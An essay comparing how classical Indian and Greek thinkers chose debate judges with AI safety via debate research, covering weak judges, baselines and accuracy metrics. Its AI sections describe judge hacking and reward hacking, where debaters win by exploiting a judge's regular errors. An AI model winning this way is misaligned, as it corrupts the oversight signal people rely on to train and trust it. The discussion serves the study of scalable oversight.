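# Qualifications and neutrality of the judge in classical disputation and AI debate

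## What a debate judge does and what can be asked of one

A debate judge is whoever gives the verdict in a dispute between two sides: one person, a panel or, in recent years, an AI model. Writers on debate in ancient India and Greece disagreed about who was fit for the role. The Indian writers set the strictest requirements. They wanted judges who were learned in both sides' doctrines, free of attachment and hostility, and familiar with the rules of debate. Much later, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested in *AI safety via debate* that a human judge could be less capable than either of the two AI systems debating and still give verdicts good enough to train them on.

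If the debaters know more than the judge, however, it is unclear why anyone should trust the verdict. Courts faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1901 the American jurist Learned Hand asked how a jury could choose between two experts whose opinions rest on experience the jurors don't have, a passage discussed in Bracewell's *'Williams' Tackles 'Frye' and Scientific Evidence*. The jury needs experts only because it can't answer the question alone, so it seems badly placed to say which expert is right. In philosophy, Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts is the most credible. A layperson who can't check a claim may still notice that one expert keeps leaving objections unanswered, and the case for debate depends on how much a judge can learn from such signs.

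### The judge's jobs

The word "judge" covers several jobs, which needn't all fall to one person. Udayana, an eleventh-century philosopher of the Nyāya school (the Indian school best known for its logic), listed five, which Sudo translates in *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory*. Judges settle the debate's procedure and style, fix the order in which the two sides speak, establish each side's merits and faults, make a debater aware that he has lost, and explain the result to the public. Udayana assigned the further task of showing the debaters honour or disrespect to a presiding officer, typically a king.

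A judge's duties are to fix the procedure, rule on faults, decide the winner and announce the result, and each requires something different. Announcing a result takes authority more than learning. Ruling on faults requires knowing what counts as one. The Nyāya school listed twenty-two "points of defeat", any of which loses the debate for the person who commits it. One is saying something that neither the audience nor the opponent can understand. Another is failing to restate a proposition that the audience has understood and heard three times. A judge who catches one of these faults can name the loser without knowing whose thesis is true. Deciding who is right is harder, and it is the task people have in mind when they doubt that an ignorant person could judge a debate.

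Researchers who run AI debates divide the work differently, fixing the number of turns and the length of the speeches in advance. For reading questions, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also supplied a software tool to check that quotations came from the text. (LLMs are large language models, AI systems that write prose.) The judge only has to pick the right answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave their human judges a little more to do. These judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, with a small penalty to their score for each extra round.

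### Three demands on a judge

A "qualified" judge can mean one who is competent, one who is impartial, or one who knows the rules. Competence requires both knowledge of the subject and skill in weighing arguments, and a judge may have one without the other. Someone trained in logic but not in medicine can notice that a doctor's reply misses the objection, while an experienced doctor may overlook it.

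Impartiality means having no stake in the outcome, no attachment to a side, and no tendency to respond to features irrelevant to the question. Judges who try to be fair, or who have nothing to gain, can still be influenced by irrelevant features. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists among the known failings of AI judges a bias towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own output.

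An expert and neutral judge can still reach a wrong verdict by not knowing the rules of the debate, a qualification that is easy to underrate. Suppose two engineers dispute whether a town should close its old footbridge. The judge built bridges for thirty years, lives in another county and has never met either engineer. The rules forbid new evidence in a closing speech because the other side has no turn left to answer it. The engineer who wants the bridge closed presents a corrosion report in her closing speech anyway. The judge, who never learned the rule, finds the report alarming and decides for closure. The other engineer knew that the town had replaced the corroded section the year after the report, but had no chance to say so.

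### Truth-seeking and victory-seeking debate

How much a debate needs a judge depends on what the debaters want. Sudo reports that almost all the Indian schools distinguished debates between people who wish to know the truth from debates between people who wish to win. In a truth-seeking debate (Sanskrit *vāda*), the parties take opposed standpoints, argue for and against them using recognised means of knowledge and hypothetical reasoning, and contradict nothing that they hold as settled. This is roughly how the *Nyāyasūtra*, the founding text of the Nyāya school, defines it in Keating's translation (*The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, 2021). The argument must have five steps, as in the stock example: there is fire on the mountain; because there is smoke; where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; the mountain is like the kitchen; so there is fire on the mountain.

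Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a Kashmiri philosopher of the same school who lived around 900, accepted that both parties may be certain when the debate begins. He thought they begin to doubt partway through, once each has seen the strength of the other's argument, and that the debate ends when they have established one of the two standpoints.

Victory-seeking debate takes the form of *jalpa*, in which both sides defend a thesis, or *vitaṇḍā*, in which one side only attacks. In both, Nyāya philosophers let debaters twist an opponent's words and use specious rejoinders. The *Nyāyasūtra* defends such tactics by comparing them to the hedge of thorns that people put round young shoots. Jayanta defended them with a story. A conceited visitor to a hermitage sneers at the teacher's logic in front of his pupils, and the teacher can't for the moment remember the proper proof. If he lets the man leave unanswered,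 the pupils will conclude that their teacher lost, and other people will stop believing a true doctrine. Jayanta thought it better to beat the visitor with a trick. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti rejected this view and recognised only one kind of debate, which good people conduct for one another's benefit and without sophistry.

In a truth-seeking debate, a party who sees that the other is right can end the debate by saying so. Later Nyāya authors concluded that such a debate needs no judge, because the debaters already have every quality a judge would have and don't seek honour. A judge may still attend. In a play by Jayanta that Keating discusses, the arbiters agree to assess a debate on condition that the speakers avoid tricks and envy. In a victory-seeking debate, neither side has a reason to concede and both have a reason to hide their mistakes, so someone else has to decide. That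 person also has to see through the debaters' tricks, so judging is more demanding when the debaters are less honest.

In Plato's *Republic*, the need for a judge depends on how people argue, not on their motives. Socrates and Glaucon want to answer Thrasymachus, who claims that injustice benefits a person more than justice does. Socrates says that if they answer his speech with one of their own, they will have to count and measure the advantages each side lists, and they will need judges to decide. If they instead get agreement at each step, they will be "both judges and pleaders". Glaucon chooses the second method. Thrasymachus is not a friendly partner and has already accused Socrates of trickery, so stepwise agreement seems able to work without goodwill, at least while the other party answers sincerely. A little later, Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes what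 he is saying.

### How AI debate works

AI debate is victory-seeking under the Indian classification, since Irving and colleagues set it up as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who won. In their example about choosing a holiday, one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

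The training algorithm then uses the verdict to reward whatever the winner did, so over many debates the systems produce more of what wins. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case honesty wins. Once training is over, the debates can stop, and a user who asks a question gets just the opening answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report training of this kind on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the reward.) One model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution, while a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge did not change during training, so any regular mistakes it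 made remained for the debaters to find. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting such mistakes instead of by being right.

A wrong verdict therefore has effects beyond the debate it decides, and those effects depend on the direction of the error. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who endorses a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward.

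### What to compare a verdict with

The usual score is judge accuracy, the share of a judge's verdicts that match the known correct answer. This figure is close to useless on its own, because the judge may have known the answer beforehand. Researchers therefore also measure direct answering, in which the judge answers without hearing any argument. They often add consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one answer. Suppose three judges face the same two-answer questions and score as follows (the numbers are invented).

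| Judge | Direct answering | After consultancy | After debate | Debate minus direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 70% | +20 points |
| B | 85% | 78% | 80% | −5 points |
| C | 70% | 60% | 70% | 0 points |

Only A learned anything from the debaters. B has the highest score after debate but would have done better without it. C did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when answering alone.

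Experiments have found a contrast close to the one between A and B. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after a debate, using each judge's prior belief as the baseline. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model was still more than twenty points ahead of the humans after the debate, although debate had helped only the humans.

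Comparisons between debate and consultancy need some care. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy as a baseline, told the consultant to argue for the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates the output of one system and may reward what merely sounds true. Judges in their experiment reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. But a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues conceded about their own 2024 results. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend whatever answer it had produced. They also tested a judge who saw that answer without any argument for it, which separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the advocacy.

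Even a sound baseline can mislead if the judge favours one verdict. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who approves all of them scores 80% but detects no errors. For this reason Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two types of verdict. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with what share of the cases that deserve it the judge finds. The judge who approves everything gets about 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

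The debaters' advantage over the judge also needs measuring. Elasky and colleagues measured the capability gap, or difference in ability, by having debater and judge solve the problems alone. On a set of abstract visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a debater, solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller for one pair on programming problems, where the debater solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. In an information gap, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a stand-in for a capability gap because AI systems in 2018 were still weaker than people at most tasks, and an experimenter could give the debaters more information in place of greater ability. Michael and colleagues also used an information gap, with debaters who had read a science fiction story and judges who hadn't. In 91% of the debates the judge began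 within five points of even odds, so answering without a debate would have been little better than guessing.

A gap in information is an imperfect stand-in for a gap in ability. One well-chosen quotation may be enough for a judge of ordinary intelligence to settle a question about a story they haven't read, but it won't help a judge who has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues fit this distinction. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, judges generally did better with debate than when answering alone, and better still when they read the article themselves. When judge and debaters saw the same material, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Experiments that only withhold information from the judge therefore can't settle whether a less able judge is good enough.

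Four positions on who may judge a debate have had serious defenders. Nyāya and Jain writers in India wanted a learned and impartial panel that both sides accept. In Plato, Socrates objects that no inferior may preside over his betters. Others leave the decision to a master whose command of the subject the disputants already acknowledge. Irving and colleagues hold that a judge weaker than the debaters is enough if the debaters can expose each other's errors in terms the judge understands.

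## The learned and impartial panel in Indian debate theory

The oldest detailed Indian advice on debate, in the *Carakasaṃhitā*, treats the audience as a hazard that a debater should assess before agreeing to speak. This medical compendium, roughly two thousand years old, recommends debate between physicians as a way of learning. Physicians also had a trade to protect, and Preisendanz (2009), in *Logic, Debate and Epistemology in Ancient Indian Medical Science*, suggests that they used debates, sometimes ruthlessly, to neutralise rival schools and quacks. The compendium divides debates into peaceful and hostile ones, using terms closely related to the words for peace and war in Indian manuals of statecraft.

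### Sizing up the assembly

Before a hostile debate, the physician should compare his own strengths with his opponent's and then classify the assembly (*pariṣad*, literally "those sitting around"). An assembly is either learned or ignorant, and either friendly, neutral or hostile towards him, which makes six kinds. According to Prets (2000), in *Theories of Debate, Proof and Counter-Proof in the Early Indian Dialectical Tradition*, he should take on only an equal or weaker opponent and never debate before a hostile assembly.

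Sasaki's *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic* translates a passage that allows a physician to debate a weak opponent before an ignorant assembly, as long as the assembly is friendly or neutral. The physician may speak in long, tangled sentences full of scripture, laugh at his opponent, gesture to the assembly and leave no opening for a reply. If the opponent challenges him, he can tell him to go and study for another year. Other tactics that Prets translates depend on the opponent's weakness: frightening a timid man, overwhelming an unlearned one with quotations, or attacking the half-finished sentences of a poor speaker. A learned assembly would presumably notice that none of these tactics bears on the medical question.

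The physician can also influence the assembly in advance. According to Prets, he should take its members into his confidence and get them to name a subject that he knows well or that will give his opponent trouble. When the debate opens, he pretends that the assembly will choose the subject and the rules for itself, so an onlooker would think the procedure fair.

This physician wants listeners who are ignorant, friendly and won over in advance. Later authors required judges to know both doctrines, favour neither side and have the consent of both debaters. These requirements would have prevented his plan, though they may not have been written with him in mind.

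### From audience to judge

In the *Carakasaṃhitā* the assembly matters because its opinion makes or ruins reputations. The *Nyāyasūtra* gives it a slightly more formal place. Sudo finds the word *pariṣad* ("assembly") in its definitions of two points of defeat, both of which depend on whether the audience has understood something. The audience sets a standard of intelligibility but is not asked to decide who won.

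Under a rule that Keating mentions in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, a debater who fails to point out an opponent's fault commits a fault himself. If the proponent commits a fault and the opponent misses it, neither can be relied on to report the oversight. The opponent doesn't know about it, and the proponent can't report it without confessing to the original fault. Vātsyāyana, who wrote a commentary on the *Nyāyasūtra* in about the fourth century, says that the assembly names the overlooked fault when someone asks who is defeated. The assembly can do this only if it has followed the argument better than at least one of the debaters.

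Uddyotakara, who commented on Vātsyāyana's work about a century later, hardly uses the old word for the assembly and writes instead of the *prāśnika*, or "inquirer". Sudo thinks the term may have come from the Buddhists, since Uddyotakara uses it mostly when attacking their definition of debate as convincing the head person in the assembly. The *Nyāyapraveśaka*, a sixth-century manual by the Buddhist Śaṅkarasvāmin, similarly defines a demonstration as a way of making clear to the judges something they had not understood.

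On these Buddhist definitions, a debater now has to convince the judges rather than the opponent, so the choice of judges matters more. If a proof succeeds when the judges grasp it, slow judges limit what anyone can prove, and gullible judges accept claims that nobody has proved.

Courts of law probably influenced the role too. Sudo points out that *sabhā* (an assembly or court), *sabhya* (one of its members) and *prāḍvivāka* (a chief judge) are common words in legal works such as the *Manusmṛti*, and infers that debate theorists borrowed them at some point. In *Evolution of the Concept of Judges in Philosophical Argumentation and Judicial Contexts*, Sudo (2025) also connects the norms for a debate judge's character and conduct with those in the legal literature. It is less clear how much debate theory as a whole owed to the courts. According to a review in *Sambodhi 1978 Vol 07* (1978),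 Esther Solomon argues in *Indian Dialectics* that legal practice played a large part in the development of debate, but she considers it hazardous to say that debate theory began there.

However, a court assessor is an imperfect model for a judge of philosophy. Two farmers disputing a boundary live under the same law, and an assessor can know that law without favouring either of them. A Buddhist and a Brahmin disputing whether the Veda is eternal share no such code, so a judge who applies the Brahmin's authorities has already partly decided the case in the Brahmin's favour.

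### The presiding officer and the panel

By about 900, Jayanta Bhaṭṭa had distinguished the presiding officer from the judges whom that officer appoints. Bhāsarvajña, probably his contemporary, is the first Nyāya author Sudo knows of to state explicitly that a debate has four parts: proponent, opponent, presiding officer and judges. Jain authors adopted the same scheme and called it *caturaṅga* ("having four limbs"). Varadarāja, a twelfth-century Nyāya author, also mentions a clerk.

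Udayana's division of labour separates learning from power. Asaṅga, a Buddhist of about the fourth century, listed the places where people might hold a debate, including a king's residence, the residence of government officials, and a gathering of ascetics and Brahmins. He described only the ascetics and Brahmins as skilled in doctrine. A king could give a debate importance and enforce its result, but he might not know who had argued better. Under Udayana's scheme he didn't need to, because the judges told him whom to honour.

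That arrangement gives the king much influence if he also picks the judges, as in Jayanta's version. Varadarāja limited this influence by requiring that the judges be acceptable to both debaters, and that the presiding officer be acceptable to the debaters and the judges. He also wanted the officer to be free from passion and able to tell correctly who had lost. Such an officer could catch a corrupt panel, but a king with that much discernment would have little need for a panel. The Jain author Vādidevasūri wanted the presiding officer to have intelligence, authority, lordliness, patience and impartiality, which sounds more like a description of someone who can keep order among scholars.

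### What the judges had to be

The surviving lists of a judge's qualifications are short and overlap heavily. Sudo translates the lists by Varadarāja, Vādidevasūri and Madhva, the thirteenth-century founder of the dualist school of Vedānta. In *Parikshamukham*, Ghoshal quotes the Sanskrit verse on these qualifications by Hemacandra, who was a Jain like Vādidevasūri.

| | Varadarāja | Vādidevasūri | Hemacandra | Madhva |
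|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Accepted by both sides | Accepted by both sides | Wanted by both sides | None mentioned |
| Learning | Versed in the essence of both doctrines | Familiar with the truth of both doctrines, erudite | Knows his own doctrine and the other's | Proficient in all sciences |
| Fairness | Free from passion and hatred | Impartial | Balanced like a scale | Free from passion and hatred |
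| Skill | Understands, remembers and explains what others say | Bright, with a good memory | Practised in debate | Highly intelligent and able to remove doubts, if judging alone |
| Character and standing | None mentioned | Patient | Patient, of good family | Devoted to Viṣṇu |
| Number | Odd, at least three | None mentioned | None mentioned | One, or an odd number |

Some of these requirements follow from the work. A judge in a spoken debate has to remember the argument, which is why memory appears in two of the lists, although Varadarāja's clerk could have helped with this. Scholarship alone was not enough, because Udayana expected judges to make the loser see that he had lost and to explain to the public what had happened. Good family is harder to justify. It may have made a verdict more respectable, but it has no obvious connection with getting the verdict right.

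The requirement that judges be learned has a stronger defence, best illustrated by a case from Dharmakīrti that Sasaki describes. The proponent gives a correct proof, the opponent raises a mistaken objection, and the proponent fails to answer it. Dharmakīrti ruled that neither has won or lost, because the opponent has found no real fault and the proponent hasn't made the truth clear, having left the opponent's mistake uncorrected.

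To reach that result, someone has to know that the objection is mistaken even though neither debater has said so. A judge who relies on what the debaters point out to each other will see an unanswered objection and rule for the opponent. A learned judge has an advantage when the debater who should expose an error doesn't, and the size of that advantage depends on how often this happens.

Nyāya authors wrote far more about what makes a good judge than about what makes a good debater. According to Sudo, this is because a debater's fitness shows in the validity of their reasoning. A competent judge will rule against a debater who reasons badly, but nothing in the debate tests the judge in a comparable way, so the theorists had to set requirements for judges beforehand.

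The odd number is presumably meant to prevent ties. With three judges, one partial judge also can't decide the outcome alone. Whether a panel makes the verdict more accurate depends on the judges. If each of the three is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority will be right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. And if all three learned the same mistake from the same teacher, the panel is no better than one judge. An odd number therefore can't replace the other qualifications. Madhva is similarly cautious about a judge sitting alone, who must have no doubts, be able to remove everyone else's, and be free from all faults.

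### Which debates need a panel

Uddyotakara ultimately held that judges are necessary when people debate for profit, honour and fame, but not in a friendly debate between a teacher and a pupil.

The judge doesn't have to identify every debating trick alone. Vācaspatimiśra, a Nyāya commentator of about the tenth century, imagines a debater protesting that his opponent has cheated, and the judges asking him what kind of cheating it was. He uses the scene to justify teaching students about sophistry, since a debater who can't answer is in trouble. This division of labour is sensible because the debater being tricked has the strongest motive to spot the trick, and the judges then have a specific charge to consider.

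In the mixed case, where only one party wants to win, Bhāsarvajña still seems to call for judges. A person without passion would prefer to avoid such a debate, but a conceited opponent may provoke him and leave him no way out. He should then accept a debate with all four parts, to benefit others and to protect knowledge, which Bhāsarvajña likens to a sprout that Buddhists and other wild animals would otherwise eat.

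Vācaspatimiśra also considered judges unnecessary when both parties want the truth. The Nyāya reason is that such debaters already have a judge's qualities. For impartiality, this is close to true by definition. Jayanta called truth-seeking debate "dispassionate" (*vītarāga*), and the lists of a judge's qualities also include freedom from passion.

The argument works less well for learning. The *Nyāyasūtra* lists the pupil among the people with whom a seeker should hold a friendly discussion, and a pupil may be free of envy but ignorant of much of the subject. Even two learned and honest friends can share a false assumption, and then neither will correct it. A Nyāya philosopher could reply that the result of a friendly debate is always open to revision. Keating explains that the certainty that ends a discussion does not rule out all future doubt, and that people may take up the question again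 with new speakers. Later revision limits the damage, but a philosopher who gives this reply concedes that an outsider might have noticed something the friends missed.

Jayanta's own play doesn't fit the Nyāya position neatly. Its arbiters assess a debate between a Buddhist monk and a student of Mīmāṃsā, a school that defends the authority of the Veda. The two are adversaries from opposed traditions arguing before an audience, yet Jayanta presents their exchange as a truth-seeking debate. Keating argues that opponents can pursue the truth provided that both accept rational norms. He also finds an unresolved tension in Jayanta's work, because in his treatise Jayanta comes closer to saying that truth-seeking debate should be like that between a teacher and a pupil.

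Dharmakīrti wanted other people present for a different reason, which was that they could learn from the debate even if the opponent did not. He held that good people argue before witnesses by stating correct proofs and pointing out real faults, so that if the opponent still doesn't understand, the bystanders at least don't leave with the wrong idea. He dismissed the claim that one may use tricks to protect the truth, remarking that the same excuse would cover scratching an opponent, slapping him, attacking him with weapons or setting him on fire.

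Hemacandra went further and defined debate as the stating of proofs and refutations before judges and others in order to protect the truth. *Nirgrantha-2* summarises a Jain account of debate that distinguishes truth-seekers who want to establish the truth in themselves from those who want to establish it in other people. This distinction suggests why a truth-seeker might need judges. Someone who wants to establish the truth in another person believes that he already has it. He may be sincere and uninterested in fame, and still be slower than others to see a flaw in his own argument. The Nyāya case for doing without judges fits people who are trying to make up their own minds much better than it fits him.

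### A judge devoted to Viṣṇu

Madhva required every judge, whether sitting alone or on a panel, to be devoted to the god Viṣṇu, because he held that all virtuous people are. Within his theology, this is as reasonable as requiring honesty, since a person without devotion is not good and so should not be a judge.

A Buddhist opponent would disagree, because if the question is whether God exists, Madhva's rule admits only judges who have already answered it. Even if they were fair in every other respect, felt no hatred for the Buddhist and understood his doctrine perfectly, he would have little hope of a favorable verdict. The rule also gives him no veto over the judges, since Madhva's verses on them don't mention the consent of the parties.

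The requirement does less harm among people who share the faith. If two followers of Viṣṇu disagree about the meaning of a passage, a third follower can decide without putting either at a disadvantage. The *History of Indian Philosophy* reports that Madhva also required all discussions to rest on scriptural texts and forbade twisting those texts with specious argument. For debaters who accept them, the scriptures serve as a body of law binding on both sides, which the borrowing from the courts had left out. But Madhva's followers were well known for attacking rival schools, and a rival who didn't accept the scriptures had no reason to accept a verdict based on them.

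Madhva stated his commitment openly, where anyone could object to it, but other accounts of the judge also depended on doctrinal commitments. Vādidevasūri wanted judges who were familiar with the truth of both doctrines, and the two parties would not agree on what that truth was. They could also disagree about the rules of debate. Dharmakīrti replaced the Nyāya list of points of defeat with his own, so a judge in a debate between the two schools had to use one school's theory or the other's to decide what counted as losing.

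### Whether a learned judge can be uncommitted

Sudo notes that Indian debates were mainly about religious doctrine, such as whether an omniscient being exists. Few people would master two opposed doctrines on a question like that without forming an opinion. Most would have studied one doctrine as their own and the other to refute it. Hemacandra may even assume this in his verse. The phrase about knowing "his own doctrine and the other's" could refer simply to the doctrines of the two parties, but Asaṅga used almost the same expression for the knowledge that adorns a debater, who certainly has a side. If Hemacandra meant it in that sense, he saw no contradiction between holding a doctrine and being as balanced as a scale.

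There is a case for that view. Varadarāja and Madhva rule out passion and hatred, and a person can hold a belief without either. The judge's task is to assess the merits and faults of two performances, so a convinced Buddhist can admit that the Buddhist speaker contradicted himself twice and deserves to lose. A judge who has ruled against his own school has given better evidence of impartiality than one who claims to have no views.

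This defence works for contradictions, evasions and unintelligible speech, but it is weaker when the verdict depends on whether a reason is true. Prets gives the model proof from the *Carakasaṃhitā*: the *puruṣa* (roughly, the individual soul) is eternal because nothing produced it, just as nothing produced the ether, which is eternal. Even a fair judge who follows every step must still decide whether nothing produced the soul, and to do so he has to draw on beliefs about souls that he learned from one school or another.

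When both debaters must accept the judge, there is no need to find one without beliefs. Each debater has a motive to look for bias and often knows enough to find it. A Jain, for example, may know that a supposedly neutral scholar owes his post to the opponent's patron. Mutual acceptance also makes the result harder to dismiss, because the loser can't easily complain about a judge he approved.

Requiring both parties to accept the judge has several weaknesses. The parties and the judge may all share an assumption, in which case nobody will object to it. Two theists can accept a theist judge in good faith and build their debate on a premise that an atheist would have challenged. Consent also means little when one party is badly informed. The physician of the *Carakasaṃhitā*, having won over the assembly in private, would have benefited if his unsuspecting opponent had accepted it. And a debater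 who expects to lose can refuse every candidate. The presiding officer might overrule him, but the panel would then no longer be one that both sides accept.

The requirements of learning, impartiality and number can also conflict. Suppose nine scholars in a town are willing to judge a debate between a Buddhist and a Nyāya philosopher, but only five know both doctrines. Two of the five studied under the Nyāya philosopher's teacher, and two live in the Buddhist's monastery. If each side rejects the other's associates, only one qualified judge remains, and Varadarāja wanted at least three. The debaters can accept that judge and hope he comes near Madhva's standard for a judge who sits alone. Otherwise they must readmit scholars they rejected or fill the two empty seats from the four who don't know both doctrines.

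## Inferior, equal or superior: Plato's objection to appointing a judge and the answers to it

The Indian writers who called for a panel assumed that suitable judges existed. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that no one is suitable to judge a debate between the wisest people available. Any judge would be inferior, equal or superior to the debaters, and he objects to each.

Plato sets the scene in the house of Callias, a wealthy Athenian (Lamb's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924). Socrates is questioning Protagoras, the most famous of the sophists, who taught argument for a fee. Socrates wants short answers, but Protagoras replies that he would never have made his name if he had argued in whatever way his opponents demanded. Socrates gets up to leave, and Callias grabs his cloak. Alcibiades sides with Socrates, complaining that Protagoras draws out each answer until most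 listeners have forgotten the question. Critias thinks the company should back neither man. Then Hippias, another sophist, suggests that the two compromise and choose someone to monitor the length of their speeches. Everyone applauds except Socrates, who says it would be shameful to choose such a person. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone the company chooses will be inferior, equal or superior to the debaters.
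2. It isn't right for an inferior to oversee his superiors.
3. An equal would only do much as the debaters do, so there is no point in choosing him.
4. Nobody is wiser than Protagoras, and pretending that somebody is would insult him.
5. So the company should choose nobody.

Socrates proposes that he and Protagoras take turns instead. Protagoras can ask questions first, and Socrates will show him how a person ought to answer, and then they will swap. If Protagoras doesn't answer properly, everyone will beg him not to spoil the conversation. Socrates tells the company that they don't need a single supervisor because "you will all supervise it together".

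### How good the argument is

In another translation of Plato's *Protagoras*, Hippias asks only for "an arbiter or overseer or president" who will prescribe the proper length of the speeches. This task doesn't obviously require wisdom, since Athenian courts timed speakers with a water clock. But Socrates could reply that the proper length of an answer depends on the question, and that whoever sets it must follow the argument to tell a long answer that the subject requires from one that hides an evasion. The objection therefore has some force even against a timekeeper, and more against a judge who decides who is right.

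In the first premise, Socrates ranks everyone on a single scale of wisdom, but judging takes several abilities. A man might know less than Protagoras about virtue but be better at remembering what Protagoras said earlier in the debate. One debater may also be wiser than the other, so a candidate could be superior to one and inferior to the other. Socrates doesn't address this case.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose two translators disagree about a sentence in a contract. Each has already defended her version in front of the client and would be embarrassed to withdraw it. A third translator who is no better than either of them can still be useful, because she hasn't committed to a version. The argument leaves out this difference between the debaters and a judge of equal ability.

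Socrates may not mean the fourth premise seriously, since he adds that he himself wouldn't mind having a supervisor. But it raises a real difficulty, because when the leading people in a subject disagree, there may be nobody above them to ask. Protagoras may be in that position, unlike a beginner, who can always find someone who knows more.

Socrates' own proposal seems to violate the second premise. If it is wrong for one inferior to oversee Protagoras, it is hard to see why a roomful of inferiors may do so. They do oversee him, since Plato reports that they all resolved to adopt the plan and that Protagoras, though very unwilling, had to agree. So either inferiors may sometimes supervise their betters, or a group can be fit to judge even when none of its members is.

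### What the company does with its power

Plato immediately shows the arrangement in practice. Protagoras begins with an ode by the poet Simonides, which Socrates agrees is well composed. Simonides writes that it is hard to become good, but later criticises the sage Pittacus for saying that it is hard to be good. Protagoras says the poet has condemned his own statement, and many of the listeners cheer. Socrates says the words and the applause left him dizzy, as if a skilful boxer had hit him, and that he turned to Prodicus to gain time.

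Prodicus is the expert on fine differences between words. He comes from the same place as Simonides, and Socrates openly asks him to rescue his townsman. Prodicus agrees that becoming good and being good are different, which removes the contradiction. Socrates next suggests that Simonides used "hard" to mean "bad". Prodicus endorses that too, although it would make Pittacus say that it is bad to be good. Protagoras objects that everyone knows what "hard" means. Socrates at once agrees and says that Prodicus must have been joking.

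Plato is probably making fun of all of them, so one shouldn't treat the episode as a test of group judging. Still, the failures are believable. The crowd cheered a clever point before it had heard a reply. The expert, who had a tie to one side, accepted a reading that his knowledge should have ruled out, and Protagoras, the opponent, caught the mistake.

Prodicus had earlier advised the listeners to be "joint, but not equal" hearers, listening to both men but giving more heed to the wiser. This is sensible for a listener who already knows which man is wiser, but one who has to work that out from the debate can't follow the advice in time for it to help.

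### The doctor before the ignorant

Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925) makes a much fuller case against an inferior judge. Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, says that he has often visited the sick with his brother Herodicus, a physician, and persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery they had refused. He adds that if an orator and a physician competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the physician would have no chance.

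Socrates replies to this boast that the orator, who doesn't know medicine, can beat the physician only in front of people who don't know it either. So an ignorant speaker persuades an ignorant audience better than an expert does. Socrates also gets Gorgias to agree that nobody could teach a large crowd about important matters in a short time, so a speaker in court can give the jurors only belief, not knowledge.

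The story about Herodicus complicates this a little, because there Gorgias's persuasion did the patients good. A physician had already decided on the treatment, and the patients made the right decision for reasons that had nothing to do with medicine. They would presumably have agreed just as readily if a quack had sent Gorgias. Such listeners aren't necessarily wrong most of the time, but whether they are right depends on who sends the orator.

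Later in the dialogue Socrates predicts that if somebody put him on trial, he would be like a doctor whom a cook prosecutes before "a bench of children". He imagines the cook telling the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and gives them bitter drinks, whereas he himself used to stuff them with nice things. If the doctor answered truthfully that he had done it all for their health, the children would howl.

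The assembly and the children fail for different reasons. Citizens choosing a public physician want a good one but can't recognise him, so teaching them some medicine would help. The children could learn what each treatment is for and still vote for the cook, because they judge by what is pleasant. A judge may therefore be inferior in knowledge or in what he cares about, and evidence can correct only the lack of knowledge.

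The doctor also does little in both examples. He makes one true statement, and Callicles agrees with Socrates that the doctor would then be at a loss. A more resourceful doctor might ask the cook which sick child had ever recovered on a diet of cake, or might call as a witness a child who had hated the medicine and was now well. Socrates doesn't let him question the cook at all, although Socrates himself deals with orators by questioning them. Those who defend a judge weaker than the debaters rely on the kind of questioning that these examples leave out.

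The *Gorgias* gives good reason to doubt that a lay judge can tell knowledge from plausibility by comparing two speeches, but much less reason to doubt that he could do so by watching one speaker question the other. In the dialogue, Socrates questions Gorgias in front of an audience, which cheers for them to continue and sees Gorgias contradict himself.

### Aristotle's ordinary judge

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle trusts ordinary listeners more than Plato does. He says that people have a natural instinct for the truth and usually reach it. What is true and just tends to prevail because it is almost always easier to prove and to believe, so if judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side are to blame. On this view, the doctor lost because he argued his case badly. Irving and colleagues rest AI debate on a similar claim, that honest debaters have the advantage.

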